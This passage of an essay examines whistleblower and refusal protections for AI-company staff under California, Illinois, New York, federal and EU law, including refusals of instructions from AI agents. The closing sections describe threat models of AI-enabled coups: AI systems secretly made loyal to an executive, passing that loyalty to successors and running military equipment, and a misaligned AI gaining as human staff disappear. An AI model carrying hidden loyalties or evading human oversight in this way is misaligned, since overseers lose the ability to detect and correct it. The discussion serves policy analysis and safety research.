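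The Act defines that risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as escaping its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

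The list also includes conduct by the model that would be murder or assault if a human did it, but only if it happens without meaningful human oversight or intervention. This condition fits willing intermediaries badly, because if an employee knowingly carried out the model's plan, the company could argue that a human had intervened and that this part of the definition did not apply.

The Act also leaves unclear who counts as a covered employee. It covers people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI, that could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. LawAI also notes that it excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

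However, the engineer could report a skipped assessment without estimating deaths. The Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety framework they publish, so skipping a required assessment would break the law. Even if she is not a covered employee, California's general whistleblower law protects her when she reports a breach.

SB 53 protects her only if she reports it to the right recipient. Outside the company, the recipient can be a federal authority or the state's attorney general. Inside it, the recipient must be "a person with authority over" her, or a covered colleague whose role allows them to investigate or fix the problem. An AI agent is not a legal person, so an objection typed to the agent that gave the instruction would probably not count, even if the agent runs her team. She should also send it to her human manager.

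Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except anyone a report accuses. Colleen Taylor had no such channel when she warned her superiors about Robodebt. Monthly updates would have made them keep recording their inaction in writing, though it would not have forced them to act.

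### Refusing in California

SB 53 leaves the state's general labor law in force but adds no clause on refusing an instruction. Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law or regulation. SB 53 widens this protection by turning a large developer's safety promises into legal duties, so staff who refuse to breach them are protected. It should not matter that an AI agent gave the instruction, because section 1102.5 concerns how the employer treats the employee afterwards.

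But an employee who refuses must be right that the activity would have been illegal. The California Court of Appeal (2019) held that the employee must identify the specific activity and the specific law, and that the court then decides whether the activity would have broken that law. A jury had awarded the employee in that case, Patrick Nejadian, $300,000 for retaliation, but the appeal court reversed the judgment for lack of evidence (Oncidi, *Employee Failed To Present Sufficient Evidence At Trial To Support Retaliation Claim*).

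The standard for reporting is lower. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* describes a case in which an employee had misread the law. The court held that this did not necessarily defeat his claim, because someone who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a law.

Suppose another team had already finished the assessment without telling the engineer. The law would still protect her for emailing her suspicion to her manager, but not for refusing to publish the model, because publishing it would have been legal. Yet if she had been right, refusing would have prevented harm more quickly than sending the email.

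An employee would be safest both refusing a harmful task and reporting it, but the company could still say that it dismissed her for refusing and not for reporting. Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The company might argue that her refusal to do an assigned task was such a reason.

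The penalties are small for companies of this size. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which LawAI calls meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

If the engineer had stayed at the factory, SB 53 would not cover her, because her employer uses an AI agent but does not train one. Her right to refuse might still be stronger there. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to California employment law, notes that employers may not dismiss someone for refusing work that violates safety standards and creates a hazard to the employee or her fellow workers. Robot arms that keep moving near people would be a good example. An engineer at an AI developer is more likely to face a danger to strangers, which this rule does not cover.

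### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. Its whistleblower section, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, covers nearly the same reports and the same kind of employee as California's. The Illinois law omits California's rule on the burden of proof, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a breach in good faith. The Whistleblower Act already protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

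Legislators left the Whistleblower Act's refusal provision unchanged, and it is more generous than California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/20* bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to do something she believes in good faith would break the law. An engineer in Chicago who refused because of an honest mistake about the assessment would therefore still be protected.

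New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that the bill would protect employees who reported dangerous activities. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits these protections. The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no clause on employees, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

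Of the three states, New York has the strongest protection for refusal, under one of those other laws. The labor law published by the New York State Senate bars an employer from retaliating against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that she reasonably believes is illegal. It also protects her if she reasonably believes the activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal.

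| Law | When it protects refusal |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No clause on refusal |
| California, Labor Code | The activity really would break a law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No clause on refusal |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | The employee believes in good faith that taking part would break a law |
| New York, RAISE Act | No clause on employees |
| New York, labor law | The employee reasonably believes that the activity is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public |

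The difference matters most for harms that no law yet forbids, which are likely to be common with a new technology. If an AI agent found a dangerous but legal shortcut, New York law would protect an engineer who refused to take it, while California or Illinois law would protect her only if some regulation applied.

### Federal and European law

As introduced by senators from both parties in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI staff who report serious dangers from AI as well as those who report violations of the law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still urging Congress that August to expand the proposed protections before passing them. Existing federal safety rules protect some refusals to work, mainly by employees who reasonably fear death or serious injury to themselves.

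The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than California's law, including contractors, and the EU's AI Act extends it to reports that a company has broken the Act. The directive protects reporting and public disclosure but has no clause on refusing an instruction.

Two other European rules come closer. The AI Act requires that people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk be able to disregard or reverse their output. This governs how companies design and staff such systems, but it does not forbid a company to dismiss an overseer for using that power too often. A 1989 workplace safety directive protects workers who act to avert serious and imminent danger to themselves or others when they cannot reach their superior. It would help an engineer who cannot reach her manager during a night shift, but not one whose manager has told her to proceed.

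### What companies have promised

Companies can promise more than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic released a new version of its safety policy, in which it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

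Outside auditors could make refusing easier, though they would not give an employee the right to refuse. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster. An auditor could ask how many instructions staff had refused in the past year and what had happened to those who refused. If there were no refusals, it could be because no instruction warranted one or because staff were afraid to say no.

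An internal safety team could also help. The engineer who declines to publish the model could take the dispute to that team, provided it does not report to the manager who wants the release.

A company could also promise its staff that nobody will lose pay or standing for delaying an AI agent's instruction in good faith until a person outside the project has reviewed it. The company would give up little, because the promise protects only a delay, not a veto. It would also cover honest mistakes, which California's law does not. But employees would have to trust the company to keep its promise, since a voluntary commitment may be hard to enforce in court.

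### What AI staff have done together

The largest collective refusal by AI staff so far was in support of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within a week, and most of the board left.

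The letter shows that staff can overrule the people formally in charge of an AI company, at least when nearly all the staff act together and the company can't run without them. It also fits Haslam and Reicher's engaged followership better than Milgram's agentic state, because the employees defied the legitimate authority out of loyalty to a leader and a shared project. Money may have mattered too, since many employees were about to sell shares at a high price and the crisis threatened the sale.

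This is not entirely reassuring, because the board existed partly to restrain the executives, and the staff's refusal removed that restraint. If employees ever felt as loyal to an AI system as they did to Altman, they might use the same power against people trying to switch it off.

Seven months later, in June 2024, only thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues report that the signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. The letter influenced lawmakers, since a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, quoted it at the start.

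One of the signatories, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His refusal is remarkable, given that five cents a shock was enough to make refusal much less common in Caspar's experiments. A company that wants staff to refuse harmful instructions should not be able to take away shares they have already earned.

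Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her colleagues probably cannot either, so the dismissal could discourage them from objecting even if the company's account is true.

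In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Asking an employer to refuse is easier than refusing a task oneself. A better example of refusal is from 2018, when nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts.

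None of these people was resisting an instruction from an AI system. The cases are also a biased sample, because refusals that are settled quietly with a manager never make the news. They suggest that AI staff act together most readily when many colleagues agree with them and they have another job waiting. An employee who gets a harmful instruction from an AI agent during routine work may not have that support or another job to go to.

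### When nobody is left to refuse

Legal protection for staff who refuse is useless once AI systems do their work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that replacing people with AI would remove one of the oldest limits on power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse, strike or report what they see. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do all these jobs, that leader would no longer need anyone's consent.

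Forethought thinks the process could begin inside an AI company. In one of its scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to refuse legal but unethical instructions, but managers object that this would reduce productivity. The chief executive could later tell the system to make its successors secretly loyal to him. Those successors could pass the loyalty on to the next generation, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment without any human employee knowing about the loyalty.

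A company that replaces engineers with AI systems may reduce the chance that anyone refuses to take part in a harmful project. To use invented numbers, suppose the project needs ten engineers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If AI systems replace eight of the engineers, the chance that at least one of the remaining two does so is about 10%. The AI systems would make up the difference only if they were willing to refuse, and copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply.

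Human refusal can help prevent a coup even though it has failed to prevent other harms. Most of Milgram's participants continued to the highest shock, and Robodebt ran for four years although staff knew that debts were false. But a coup needs the cooperation of far more people than an electric shock does, so even a low rate of refusal can stop it. A leader who isn't sure which officers would obey may also never attempt one.

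Another objection is that AI systems could be better than people at refusing. They do not depend on a salary, and their developers could train them to always reject illegal orders. Forethought partly agrees. It does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks that governments and armed forces will face pressure to make them follow the law. It recommends training AI systems used for research to refuse to build secret loyalties into models, and buying military systems from several suppliers so that one compromised model cannot control them all. But the people these refusals are meant to restrain may be able to choose how the company trains the system.

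Forethought, writing in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than anything then available, including robots that can replace soldiers. This is a good reason to doubt that armies will soon run without people. It is a weaker reason to think the danger is remote in AI companies, because nearly all their work happens on computers and needs no robots.

Forethought is mainly concerned with human leaders, but an AI system with harmful aims of its own would benefit from the same change. Each time an AI system takes over a job, the harmful system has one fewer person to persuade. There is also one fewer person who might agree to help it, but this reduces the risk only while it still needs human help.

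AI companies will probably replace their staff with AI gradually, and as teams shrink, it will be easier to tell who made a report. SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel, but if only two people know about a release, their manager can easily guess which of them complained. A company that cuts a team from ten engineers to two would therefore need to protect the remaining two more than it protected the ten, for example by requiring someone outside the project to approve any decision to dismiss them.
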